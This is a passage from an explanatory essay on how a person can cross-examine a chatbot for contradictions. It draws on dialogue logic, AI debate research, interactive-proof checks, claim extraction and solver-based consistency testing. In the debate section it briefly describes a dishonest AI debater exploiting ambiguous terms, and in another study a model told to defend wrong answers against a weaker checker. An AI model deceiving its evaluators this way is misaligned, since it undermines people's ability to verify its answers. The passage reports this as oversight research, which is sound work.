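For 70% and 50% this is about 0.04. For 1% and 79% it is about 0.14, although the gap is again 20 points. The second measure seems better to me for most practical purposes, since someone deciding whether to buy insurance cares more about the difference between 1% and 21% than the one between 50% and 70%.

More complicated checks may remain useful for longer as models improve. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 52.6% to 10.9%. They also tested *Bayes' rule*, which ties together the probabilities of two events and the probability of each given the other. Strong violations of that rule fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. (The two rules are not directly comparable at a single point in time, because the Bayes score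 is a square root, which makes small discrepancies look larger.)

### Leading the model step by step

Some contradictions lie several steps from the original claim, and the questioner has to lead the model to them, as Socrates did in conversation and lawyers do with witnesses. Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* proposes a move for this that Hamblin's and Mackenzie's games lack. The move, called *but-then*, goes from a claim to something that seems to follow from it, whereas a speaker who is asked "why p?" has to look for reasons for p.

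In his example, a man claims that there will be a lasting tax cut next year. His opponent asks whether a tax cut would produce a budget deficit, and he agrees that it would. She asks whether a deficit would lead to a fine from Brussels, and he agrees again. She then points out that there would be no money left for a lasting tax cut. He has to accept this too, and so has refuted himself. In another version, he rejects the second step because France and Germany also run deficits, and the EU is unlikely to enforce a rule against its two dominant members. His opponent accepts this and concedes his claim about the tax cut.

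Caminada concludes that someone who asks a but-then question is committed only to the claim that the other party is already committed to the consequence. The questioner need not believe the consequence, just as Socrates did not accept everything he got others to say. The question doesn't yet commit the other party to the consequence, because he can still reject the step. This fits the rule that a user's question can't add an entry to the model's list.

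Mackenzie's resolve demand can serve some of the same purposes, but it doesn't allow for links that normally hold but have exceptions, such as the one between deficits and fines. The burden of proof also differs. A speaker who claims "if p, then q" has to defend it, whereas a person asked a but-then question has to argue against the link or accept q. Caminada thinks this is fair when both parties already accept the link, as two lawyers accept the general principles of their jurisdiction.

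The tenant shares few such principles with a chatbot beyond arithmetic, the calendar and what it has already told her. If she asks "But doesn't a small landlord fall outside the deposit rules?", the model may agree only because she suggested it, and any contradiction that follows will rest on her guess. She should first ask an open question, such as "Which landlords fall outside the deposit rules?" Once the model has answered, she can ask what that answer implies for her landlord.

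### The same conversation or a fresh copy

The tenant can ask her second question in the same chat, where the model has access to its first answer, or in a new chat, where it doesn't. Medieval logicians disagreed about a similar choice.

Their disagreement concerned *obligationes*, the disputations that Hamblin formalised as the Obligation game. Uckelman points out in *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems* that Hamblin cited them as an inspiration for his work on dialogue. In these disputations, the respondent agrees to uphold a starting statement, often a false one, and then concedes, denies or doubts whatever the opponent puts forward.

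The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* compares two sets of rules. Under Walter Burley's rules, the respondent concedes whatever follows from the starting statement and all his earlier answers, denies whatever conflicts with them, and otherwise answers according to what he knows. Suppose he has agreed to uphold that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent says that Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line, the traditional border between the northern and southern United States. The respondent concedes this because it is true, and must then concede that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line. If the opponent makes the same two statements in the opposite order, the respondent must deny both. His answers are consistent in either order, even though the statement he is defending is false.

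Under the rules of Roger Swyneshed, who wrote in the 1330s, the respondent checks each new statement only against the starting statement, not against his earlier answers. Suppose that a man sitting in Oxford agrees to uphold that he is in Rome or running. He concedes that statement when the opponent repeats it. He also concedes that he is not in Rome and that he is not running, because both are true and neither alone conflicts with the starting statement. The three statements cannot all be true, and Swyneshed accepted this result. His rules would help a questioner, because the respondent's true answers expose the false statement he is defending.

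A model in a continuing chat, like Burley's respondent, can fit each new answer to its earlier ones. Agreement between its answers may show only that it can stay consistent. But a contradiction is harder to excuse, because the earlier answer was available to the model.

A fresh copy has no earlier answer to match, so a new chat tests whether the model gives the same answer independently of what it said before. Agreement there is better evidence that the answer is stable. It isn't independent confirmation, since both copies had the same training and can repeat the same mistake. The tenant must also give the fresh copy all the facts that she gave the first one, or she may mistake a change of context for a contradiction. (Some chatbots carry information over from earlier chats, so she may have to turn that feature off.)

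Considering two questions together can greatly affect how consistent a model's answers are. Fluri and colleagues normally asked their questions separately. In one experiment, they instead told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both at once. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So the model got better at matching the two answers it was considering together, but its forecasts did not become more consistent in general.

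A fresh copy may also give a different answer by chance, because models choose their words partly at random. Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times in the same words and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations on rewordings. The tenant can repeat her original wording in another new chat before she concludes that the rewording changed the answer.

A third option comes from research on AI debate. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-expert evaluators could get correct answers from experts. In a debate, two sides argue for different answers in front of such an evaluator. A dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and decide what it meant only after hearing the other side's reply. The researchers' remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from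 an earlier point in the debate. The copy has to choose a meaning before it is clear which one will be convenient.

The tenant can imitate this by copying the conversation into a new chat, stopping just after the disputed answer. She can then ask whether "14 days" meant working days, with the full context leading up to that answer in the chat but not her later objection. This won't help much when a long argument contains a mistake that nobody can locate, a problem debate researchers also ran into.

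### Models as cross-examiners

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one language model cross-examine another. In a single conversation, the examiner received a factual claim, asked questions about it, and could then ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. In one case, the examined model had claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, but when asked who the Greek god of marriage was, it answered Hymenaeus.

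With ChatGPT in both roles, the examiner caught more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of its false claims, depending on the set of questions. When GPT-3 played both roles, leaving out the follow-up questions reduced the share of false claims it caught by 6% to 10%. These results favour tied questions over asking a model whether it is sure, but they don't show how many false claims contradictions alone would expose, because the examiner could also use its own knowledge of the subject, which the tenant lacks. Cohen and colleagues also counted a claim as rejected when the examiner gave no clear verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of cases.

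The researchers also read 96 of the examinations. In about 60%, the examiner reworded the original question. In 87.5% of ChatGPT's successful detections, it asked about something that had to be true if the claim was. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had answered at least one of its questions incorrectly. For example, after claiming that an octahedron has eight vertices, a model answered that three edges meet at each of them. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The model's two wrong answers were consistent because both are true of a cube.

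Wrong answers to the examiner's questions also appeared in 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim. So if the tenant's second question exposes a conflict, the first answer she got may still be correct.

In later variations, some researchers trained models to give answers that a weaker model or a hurried person could check. Others compared debates with *consultancies*, in which a judge questions a single adviser, and found that judges did worse in consultancies than in debates when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

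*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports simulations with newer models and no human participants. One model gave an answer with checkable subclaims, and a second model accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 hard science questions, and the company's smaller Haiku 4.5 questioned the answers. Of the answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet had never changed, 93.5% were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers when Sonnet was told to defend them, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. That difference could easily be due to chance.

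The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. GPT-5.5 and its questioner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same test, where Gemini accepted 37% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and 74% of the right ones. The questioner's ability probably matters, although the answering models also differed.

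### How many checks are enough

Zhang and colleagues also work out how many checks a person needs to make before accepting a claim. They start from the computer science theory of *interactive proofs*, which studies how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover. The verifier cannot produce the proof but can ask for parts of it and check those. In their version, the prover is a language model, the verifier is a person, and both can make mistakes.

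In one example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the questioning starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The schedule and the records of who is available stay fixed. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If a speaker's keynote runs until 10:30 and her panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organiser rejects the claim.

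If there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one, a random check misses the violation with probability 19/20, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (19/20)^k. That probability is about 60% after ten checks, 5.1% after 58 and 4.8% after 59, so the organiser needs 59 passed checks to get it below 5%. The model cannot reduce the number of checks needed by giving clever answers, because it controls neither the choice of requirement nor the records.

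Checking each of the 20 requirements once would find the violation. Independent draws waste checks by repeating requirements. Random choice is more useful when the organiser has time for only part of the list. If she checks ten different requirements chosen at random, she has a 50% chance of finding the violation, whereas she might have no chance if the model chose the ten.

The general rule allows for human error. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, here 19/20. Let c be the lowest probability that the organiser performs a check correctly. Then a false claim passes a check, as she actually performs it, with probability at most

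q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Her evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check reduces it to zero. She accepts the claim once her evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, she needs to reach 20, which takes 59 passes if she never makes mistakes and 66 if she performs only 90% of checks correctly.

The rule works because the evidence for a false claim is never expected to grow. In each round, it rises by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise falls to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and is never expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the organiser has asked. If the model changes the schedule, though, the organiser is reviewing a new claim and has to start again.

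More checks protect the organiser against false claims, but they also give her more chances to reject a true one by mistake. If an honest model answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, a true claim passes all n rounds with probability at least (ac)^n. To guarantee an 80% chance of accepting a correct schedule after 59 checks, she and the model must both be right in about 99.6% of rounds. If she performs only 90% of checks correctly, the guaranteed chance over 66 rounds falls below 0.1%, even with a perfect model.

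A better kind of check can reduce the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues give the example of testing whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. The verifier picks a random string of zeros and ones and uses it to compare the two sides of the equation. A wrong product fails at least half the time, wherever the error is, so its chance of passing five rounds is at most 1 in 32. Among the tenant's checks, adding up the deductions is the most similar, because a single sum can reveal an error in any of them (unless errors cancel out).

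Clarifying questions do not count as evidence under this rule. When the organiser asks the model to explain an entry, it may answer fluently whether or not the schedule has a conflict, so the chance that the question exposes a false claim is unknown. The answer may still help her decide what to check next, but it uses up a round. She can also follow her suspicions in most rounds and draw a requirement at random in one round out of five, as long as the model cannot tell which rounds are random. Each pass then counts for less, because only the random draws have a guaranteed chance of finding the violation. With 20 requirements and no human error, she would need 299 passes.

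The tenant's consistency checks don't provide this kind of evidence either. She compares the model's answers with each other, whereas the organiser compares them with records the model cannot change. Nobody can tell from the wording of the tenant's questions how likely a false claim is to produce a conflict, and it may produce none, as with the model that described a cube. If a check fails, she still knows that something is wrong. But where she has a lease, receipts or dated letters, she should check the model's statements against those too.

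## Turning free conversation into entries

The homeowner's chatbot gave one short answer per turn, so each answer could go straight onto the list. Real chatbots answer in paragraphs. Suppose the tenant has told the model that her flat was furnished and that she returned the keys on 3 March, and it gives this invented reply:

> A landlord usually has 14 days to return a deposit. If the flat was furnished, it's 30. Yours was, so he has until 2 April. He can deduct the cost of cleaning, but only if he sends you receipts. Some landlords claim they can keep the whole deposit for repainting.

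She could turn this reply into entries carefully or carelessly.

| In the reply | Careful entry | Careless entry |
|---|---|---|
| "usually has 14 days" | A landlord usually has 14 days [from the return of the keys] to return a deposit. | The landlord has 14 days. |
| "If the flat was furnished, it's 30" | If the flat was furnished, the landlord has 30 days [from the return of the keys]. | The landlord has 30 days. |
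| "Yours was" | The tenant's flat was furnished. | None |
| "so he has until 2 April" | The tenant's landlord has until 2 April. | The landlord has until 2 April. |
| "only if he sends you receipts" | The landlord can deduct cleaning costs only if he sends receipts. | The landlord can deduct cleaning costs. |
| "Some landlords claim" | None about the law | Landlords can keep the whole deposit for repainting. |

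The reply is consistent, but the careless record contains a contradiction between 14 and 30 days. Dropping either qualifier alone would have created a contradiction. Without "usually", all landlords have 14 days, including those who let furnished flats. Without the "if", all landlords have 30 days, so they can't usually have 14.

The tenant added the words in brackets. She inferred them from the date, since 2 April is 30 days after 3 March. She also notes the turn number, move and status of each careful entry. The entry about furniture is a concession, because she supplied that fact herself. The entry about 2 April depends on the two entries before it and on the date she returned the keys.

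### Splitting and completing the claims

Fact-checkers face a similar task because they often break a long answer into simple claims and check each one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method in which a language model works through an answer sentence by sentence. The model first removes anything unverifiable, clears up ambiguous wording, and then splits the rest into claims.

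Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". For a record of commitments, it is sensible to stop when the model could no longer withdraw part of an entry and keep the rest. "Yours was, so he has until 2 April" therefore needs two entries, because the model might withdraw the date and still accept that the flat was furnished.

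The tenant should keep some sentences that a fact-checker would drop, such as advice. Claimify leaves advice out because nobody can verify it, but two pieces of advice can still conflict. If the model tells her to email the landlord today and later tells her not to contact him before April, she can't follow both.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on answers written by Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for every method. They found that 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source sentence and its context, and that the claims covered 88% of the verifiable content. VeriScore's claims followed from the text just as often but covered only 56%. DnD's claims covered 92%, but 11% of them did not follow from the text.

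The tenant should prefer a record with a few wrong entries to one with large gaps. If a wrong entry creates a false contradiction, she can clear it up by rereading the reply. But she has no reason to reread anything when a missing entry hides a real contradiction.

Each entry also has to make sense on its own. A reader of "They will update the policy next year" needs to know who "they" are, which policy, and which year. Claimify fills in such references if readers would probably agree on them, and puts the inferred text in brackets to mark it as less reliable. Otherwise it discards the sentence. The tenant can do better by asking the model to clarify.

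An entry can look complete but lack context needed to judge it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the entry is only "John Smith supports government regulations," a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes regulating AI may reject it, even though the original sentence was true. In a record of commitments, the shortened claim would also conflict with a later, accurate sentence about Smith's opposition to regulating AI. For about 19% of Claimify's claims, adding the missing context changed the verdict or meant that the evidence found for the short version was no longer sufficient.

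*DecMetrics* (2025) warns that extraction can also pick up examples and hypotheticals. If the model writes "Suppose your landlord had five flats", the record should not include the claim that he has five.

### Labels, duplicates and dates

A sentence can contain more than one move. "You're right about the keys, but the deadline is 30 days" is a concession and an assertion. PERSUASIO, the debate platform of Robinson and colleagues, gives each sentence one label, so it would record only one of these moves. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model can give one utterance several of eight labels. A program then applies fixed rules to update the speaker's commitments and what depends on them. Some labels, such as the one for proposing a hypothesis, don't commit the speaker to anything.

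If the user has just made three statements, a bare "I agree" from the model is hard to enter because it could apply to any or all of them. *TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for an investment assistant that has to interpret such replies from its users. Its instructions are to attach the agreement to whatever it most plausibly answers, and to leave it out if nobody could tell what that is. The tenant can instead ask the model which statements it accepts.

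Merging duplicates is risky too. PERSUASIO discards a new statement if its language model classifies it as "semantically similar" to one of the speaker's commitments. "The landlord has 14 days" and "The landlord has 30 days" are very similar sentences, and discarding the second would remove the contradiction from the record. When it is unclear whether two figures measure the same thing, TrackMem keeps both, because storing a duplicate does less harm than losing a valid figure. It also converts figures to a common scale, since a limit of 8% recorded once as 0.08 and once as 8 would look like a hundredfold revision.

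TrackMem dates each revised value instead of overwriting the old one. In one example from its test conversations, an investor raises the interest rate she uses to value a share from 7.75% to 8%, and later to 8.25%. The memory keeps all three rates and records when each applied. She then says she would add another quarter of a point if bond yields reached 4.3%. A system that treats the latest figure as current would give the wrong rate, because she was only describing what she might do.

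Cheung and colleagues tested the design with 64 questions about revised figures. TrackMem scored 86.5% with one model answering from its memory and 84.4% with another, compared with 73.4% and 80.5% for the best rival memory system. A simpler method, which looked up the parts of the conversation most similar to the question, scored 70.2% with the first model. It found the relevant passages about as often as TrackMem did across the wider set of test questions, but nothing in them marked which figure was current. (The researchers chose TrackMem's settings using the same test questions, which probably flatters it.)

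The tenant should copy TrackMem's dates but change one rule. TrackMem tracks what an investor currently thinks, so a new figure automatically replaces the old one. In her record, that rule would make every unacknowledged reversal look like an open correction. She should keep the old figure as current until the model withdraws it.

### Claims the model does not state outright

Some sentences take a claim for granted, which linguists call *presupposing* it. "Your landlord's failure to register the deposit entitles you to compensation" presupposes that the landlord did not register the deposit. The usual test is to negate the sentence and check whether it still takes the claim for granted, as "Your landlord's failure to register the deposit does not entitle you to compensation" does. The tenant should enter the failure as an assertion by the model, because the model's conclusion depends on it.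 She should not enter what her own questions presuppose until the model accepts it.

Language models can misread presuppositions. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, a study of cross-examinations from three American criminal trials, describes a prosecutor asking a witness to confirm that a man had pleaded guilty to certain charges. The witness said no and named a different charge that the man had pleaded guilty to. A model analysing the exchange interpreted the answer as correcting a suggestion that the man had not pleaded guilty at all, although the question presupposed that he had.

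Witnesses also imply things they avoid saying. In the same material, a prosecutor asks an expert witness how many courts have refused to accept him as an expert. He answers that in one case a court rejected a line of testimony that his own would have supported. He never says that a court refused him, but the paper treats the answer as an admission.

For this study, a journalist and two linguistics students judged whether each answer committed the witness to something that helped his side, hurt it or did neither, or made no real commitment. Their agreement was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Twelve model configurations averaged only 0.14 agreement with the human labels. The models may be better at noticing what an answer implies, since judging whom it helps takes more than that, and none of them is recent. But even the human judges' agreement was well short of perfect. When an entry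 rests on what an answer implies, the tenant should therefore mark it as implied and ask the model to confirm it before she builds a contradiction on it.

A quoted view commits the model only to the claim that somebody holds it. The last sentence of the reply about the deposit therefore doesn't commit the model to any view on whether landlords can keep the money for repainting. TrackMem labels each figure as the user's own, the other party's, the other party's but adopted by the user, or a third party's. Cheung and colleagues report that the live system at first stored figures from the assistant's replies as the user's commitments. It now does so only when the user states or adopts them. The tenant applies the same rule with the roles reversed, recording a claim from their own messages as the model's commitment only when the model states or adopts it.

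Claims made in role-play also need care, because the model may not be asserting them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses a language model to find promises that AI assistants make, and instructs it to exclude promises that belong to a story. If the tenant asks for a practice letter in her landlord's voice, and the letter claims that he has 60 days, the model has not asserted this unless it also endorses the claim, for example by adding below the letter that it states the law correctly.

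Most hedged answers still commit the model to something. For example, "It may be 14 days" conflicts with a later statement that the period is never shorter than 30 days. In one of the trials, the expert was asked whether police statements showed that officers had given a suspect a key detail, and he replied, "Perhaps there is no such record." *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* counts this as a concession, weakened by the hedge.

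Other answers commit the speaker to nothing. A witness in the trial of two Enron executives responded to a long accusation about his former colleagues by asking, "Are you asking me?" A chatbot can do the same by saying, "This depends on many factors, and you may wish to consult a lawyer." The record should show the tenant's question, the turn number and "no commitment", because otherwise a model that avoids every question will look consistent.

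### The PERSUASIO debates

In PERSUASIO, language models made all the entries. The debaters wrote freely, up to five sentences per turn. A model labelled each sentence as one of Prakken's six moves, and further model calls added statements to the speaker's commitments or removed them. If neither side had lost by conceding or retracting, the debate counted as a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person took part.

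Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates: 144 between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The 22 debaters were 13 students and three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The first version was the plain model, the second used separate model calls to draft and select sentences, and the third could also look up material in a database of arguments.

The researchers tested the labelling on 60 sentences, ten for each move. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a labeller finds every case of a move and applies the label to nothing else. Averaged over the six moves, all three models scored between 0.60 and 0.62. They had particular trouble telling a challenge ("why?") from a neutral question. This confusion does little damage to a record, because under Prakken's rules neither move changes the speaker's commitments. But when the researchers left out both moves,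 GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75 on the other four, and those do change the list. (Some of the remaining errors may be harmless too. Mistaking a reason for a fresh claim still adds the right statement.)

The readers' ranking, which placed every model above every student, came from 9,702 judgements by 3,234 crowdworkers, who compared four-turn excerpts. The student ranked first by debates won was 15th with the readers. The readers' favourite, GPT-4o with the database, was 13th by debates won, and the student they ranked last was tenth. The two rankings put about 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders. The study does not test whether this much disagreement could be due to chance.

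Its main weakness is that each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, whereas GPT-4o labelled the students' moves. A model that never recognised its own concessions could not lose, while one that mistook polite phrases for concessions would lose debates it was winning. The ranking by debates won therefore partly measures how readily each model classifies its own moves as concessions or retractions. Plain Mistral Medium also came second in that ranking without ever debating a person. For these reasons, the gap between the rankings is weak evidence that the models' arguments are worse than they sound.

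### Who should keep the record

The tenant would run into the same problem if she asked the chatbot to list everything it had told her. This is the quickest method, but the list is another answer from the model she is checking. If the model reversed an earlier statement without flagging the change, it may well leave that statement out, and the list will then look consistent.

The tenant could keep the record herself. She knows the facts of her case and won't confuse her own statements with the model's. But the work is slow, and people disagree even about which sentences contain a factual claim, which must be decided before splitting those sentences into individual claims. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, three annotators who knew the field made that decision for 6,490 sentences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final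 one. The tenant also wants her money back, so she may read "could" as "will" when the answer suits her.

A second model seems the best choice for a first draft of the entries, because it did not write the answers and the tenant can ask it to copy the exact words of the reply next to each entry. A model from another company is preferable, since a copy of the first may misread the same sentences. The tenant can then apply the rules for withdrawals herself, much as a program does in *Grounded Continuation*, so that the second model only has to read and label, though she still has to check its work.

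### How errors add up

If each entry has a 93% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a record of 30 entries contains 30 × 0.07 = 2.1 mistakes on average. The chance that all 30 are correct is 0.93^30, or about 11%. If each entry has a 99% chance of being correct, that chance rises to 74%.

These results depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated its source, and at that rate a record of 30 entries would have a 93% chance of being free of mistakes. Another 13 claims could not be understood without the surrounding text. A claim like "he must do it within 30 days" can be faithful to its source but is of little use in a record. If such claims count as mistakes too, the chance of a record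 without mistakes falls to 35%.

Real errors are probably not independent. If the second model misunderstands which deadline a paragraph is about, it will get several entries wrong at once. The average number of mistakes stays the same, but they fall into fewer records, so the chance of a perfect record is higher than the calculation suggests.

Mistakes in the entries matter most when the tenant thinks she has found a contradiction. If each entry has a 93% chance of being correct, three entries picked at random are all correct about 80% of the time. Three entries that conflict are less likely to all be correct, because bad entries produce conflicts. If the model rarely contradicts itself, most of the contradictions in her record could come from the record-keeper's errors. So before she makes a resolve demand, she should reread the original words behind each entry involved, usually only two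 or three sentences.

Rereading those sentences won't reveal what the record left out. If a method misses 12% of the content, as Claimify did, a record of 30 entries is missing about four others. The tenant can recover some of them by asking the model again about anything important that isn't in the record.

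## Checking the record for contradictions

The tenant now has a list of entries and wants to know whether the current ones can all be true. She can use *pairwise checking*, where she asks a model or a friend whether each pair of entries conflicts, or *set-level checking*, where she tests whether all the entries can be true together. The most rigorous form of set-level checking is to translate each entry into a logical formula and run a *solver*, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies all the formulas.

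### Six pairs and no conflict

Pairwise checking would have missed the contradiction in the insurance dialogue. The model's entries there were that the policy does not cover damage from gradual leaks (1), that a leak of more than 14 days is gradual (2), that the homeowner's leak lasted 21 days (3), and that the policy covers his damage (4). Four entries make six pairs, and both members of each pair can be true:

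| Pair | How both could be true |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The policy excludes long leaks. |
| 1 and 3 | A leak has to last a month to count as gradual. |
| 1 and 4 | His leak was sudden. |
| 2 and 3 | His leak was gradual, and the policy excludes it. |
| 2 and 4 | The policy covers gradual leaks. |
| 3 and 4 | The policy covers all leaks. |

To check the set with a solver, let L stand for "his leak lasted more than 14 days", G for "his leak was gradual" and C for "the policy covers his damage". The entries become:

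1. If G, then not C.
2. If L, then G.
3. L.
4. C.

Entry 3 makes L true, so entry 2 makes G true, so entry 1 makes C false. But entry 4 requires C to be true. No combination works, and the solver reports that the set is inconsistent. (It needs to know that 21 is more than 14. Some solvers can do the arithmetic themselves. With others, whoever translates the entry has to do it.)

Comparing entries in threes or fours can also miss contradictions. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that, for every size in a certain series, a set of claims can be inconsistent without containing a conflicting pair. Their proof is about colouring graphs, but the same reasoning applies to guests and bedrooms. Suppose that four guests slept in a house with three bedrooms, and a model says of each of the six pairs of guests that those two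 slept in different rooms. Any five of these statements can be true together, if the remaining pair shared a room, so no two of them conflict. All six cannot be true, because the guests would need four rooms. With ten guests and nine rooms, there are 45 such statements, and the contradiction appears only when all 45 are checked together.

### Finding the entries responsible

A solver that only reports "inconsistent" is little help when the record is long. To make a resolve demand, the homeowner needs a *minimal inconsistent set*, an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one member is removed.

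Suppose his record has four more entries: the excess is 500 (5), he must report damage within 30 days (6), the insurer may send an assessor (7), and he should keep photographs (8). The solver finds the eight entries inconsistent. He can then remove them one at a time, putting an entry back only if the remaining entries became consistent without it.

He first removes entry 8. The other seven are still inconsistent, so he leaves it out. The same happens with entries 7, 6 and 5. When he removes entry 4, the remaining three are consistent, since the policy may exclude his damage, so he puts entry 4 back. Without entry 3 his leak might have been short, without entry 2 a leak of 21 days might not be gradual, and without entry 1 the policy might cover gradual leaks, so he puts those three back too. Entries 1 to 4 are therefore a minimal inconsistent set, and he can put just those four to the model.

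This takes one check per entry. He and colleagues use a faster method, QuickXplain, which keeps one half of the list in place while it shrinks the other. Checking each half on its own would miss a conflict that spans both. For example, entries 1 and 2 are consistent, and so are entries 3 and 4, but all four together are not. In the homeowner's case, QuickXplain can keep entries 5 to 8 in place and find that the conflict needs all of entries 1 to 4. It then checks those four alone and finds them inconsistent, so a single check rules out entries 5 to 8. The number of checks grows with the size of the conflict times the logarithm of the length of the record, so the method saves the most checks when a long record contains a small conflict.

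A record can contain several minimal inconsistent sets, but these methods find only one at a time. The homeowner should therefore run the check again after the model withdraws a statement.

The solver may also report a conflict that comes only from a faulty translation into logic. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a problem into constraints and a solver looks for a solution. If there is none, the system shows the model a minimal set of conflicting constraints and offers two explanations. Either one of the constraints misstates the problem, or all of them are faithful and the problem has no solution. The system needs to state the second explanation because a model told only that the solver found nothing is likely to start changing correct constraints.

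Translation errors can also hide contradictions. If the translator uses different letters for "gradual leak" in entry 1 and "slow leak" in entry 2, the solver will find the four entries consistent. Some sentences don't translate well at all. "A landlord usually has 14 days" allows for exceptions, and a solver can do little with "usually".

### Asking a model about the whole list

Translating a record is laborious. An easier option is to paste the list into a chatbot and ask whether all of it can be true. In *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, Song, Son and Lee (2025) compared this with checking the statements in pairs. They gave GPT-4o sets of statements from two collections. In the first, which contains questions and answers about details of everyday objects, such as the colour of a desk, every inconsistent set includes a conflicting pair.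 In the second, some conflicts appear only when three or more sentences are read together.

The researchers scored how well GPT-4o recognised consistent and inconsistent sets, with 1 as a perfect score. When it saw the whole set, it scored 0.93 on the first collection and 0.71 on the second. When it compared pairs, and a set counted as inconsistent if any pair conflicted, it scored 0.57 and 0.49. Calling every set inconsistent would have scored 0.42.

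Pairwise checking did badly on both collections. This is surprising only for the first, where a perfect pairwise checker would have made no mistakes. Song and colleagues report that the method tended to call sets inconsistent, so its main problem on the first collection was probably false alarms.

They also trained a small network to judge whole sets. After training on both collections, it beat GPT-4o on each, but it scored only 0.43 or 0.51 on a collection it had not trained on. A tenant therefore can't count on such a tool to work on housing law.

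Models also have trouble with conflicts that involve many statements. A worst case described by He and colleagues can be pictured as a circle of lamps, where each entry in the record marks two neighbouring lamps as "same" or "different". The entries are consistent only if an even number of them are "different", so changing any one entry changes the verdict, and no small group of entries reveals the contradiction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used formulas with a similar odd-or-even structure and found that models recognise small, local inconsistencies well but struggle with those that emerge only from many constraints together. Models can also err heavily towards judging statements consistent. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B, an older model, called 80% of the inconsistent formulas consistent at the difficulty levels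 the paper focuses on.

A solver does not have this weakness. But few records of a conversation about a deposit will resemble a circle of lamps, and He and colleagues expect models to judge small groups of claims fairly reliably, so they built a program in which the model only judges whether a given group is consistent. The program uses QuickXplain to choose the groups, then deletes a small number of claims to remove every conflict it has found. They compared this with asking the model directly for the largest consistent subset of a list of about 30 claims.

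On a collection built from Wikipedia edits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept when asked directly, and 97% when the program chose the groups. Several other models also threw out far more than necessary when asked directly. On a second collection, Opus 4.6 did slightly better without the program. Every conflict planted in the Wikipedia collection was between two claims, so the result is weak evidence about conflicts like the homeowner's. It is still a good reason not to ask a chatbot to "clean up" a record. The tenant should ask which entries conflict and not delete any herself.

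A model is a poor checker of its own answers. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o answer groups of related questions and then asked it whether its answers were consistent. It identified only 39% of the groups in which its answers were inconsistent.

### How many flags are real

Pairwise checking is still useful because many contradictions involve just two entries and the question "Do these two conflict?" is easy to understand, but the checker has to ask it many times.

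A record with n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 entries make 780. Suppose that two of these pairs really conflict, and that the checker detects 80% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. On average it produces

- 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 real flags, and
- 778 × 0.01 ≈ 7.8 false ones.

Only 1.6 of 9.4 flags, or about one in six, are real, because the checker wrongly flags about 1% of harmless pairs and there are 389 harmless pairs for every real conflict. For half the flags to be real, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of harmless pairs. Longer conversations make this worse. At 80 entries there are 3,160 pairs and about 32 false alarms, while the number of real contradictions may not have changed.

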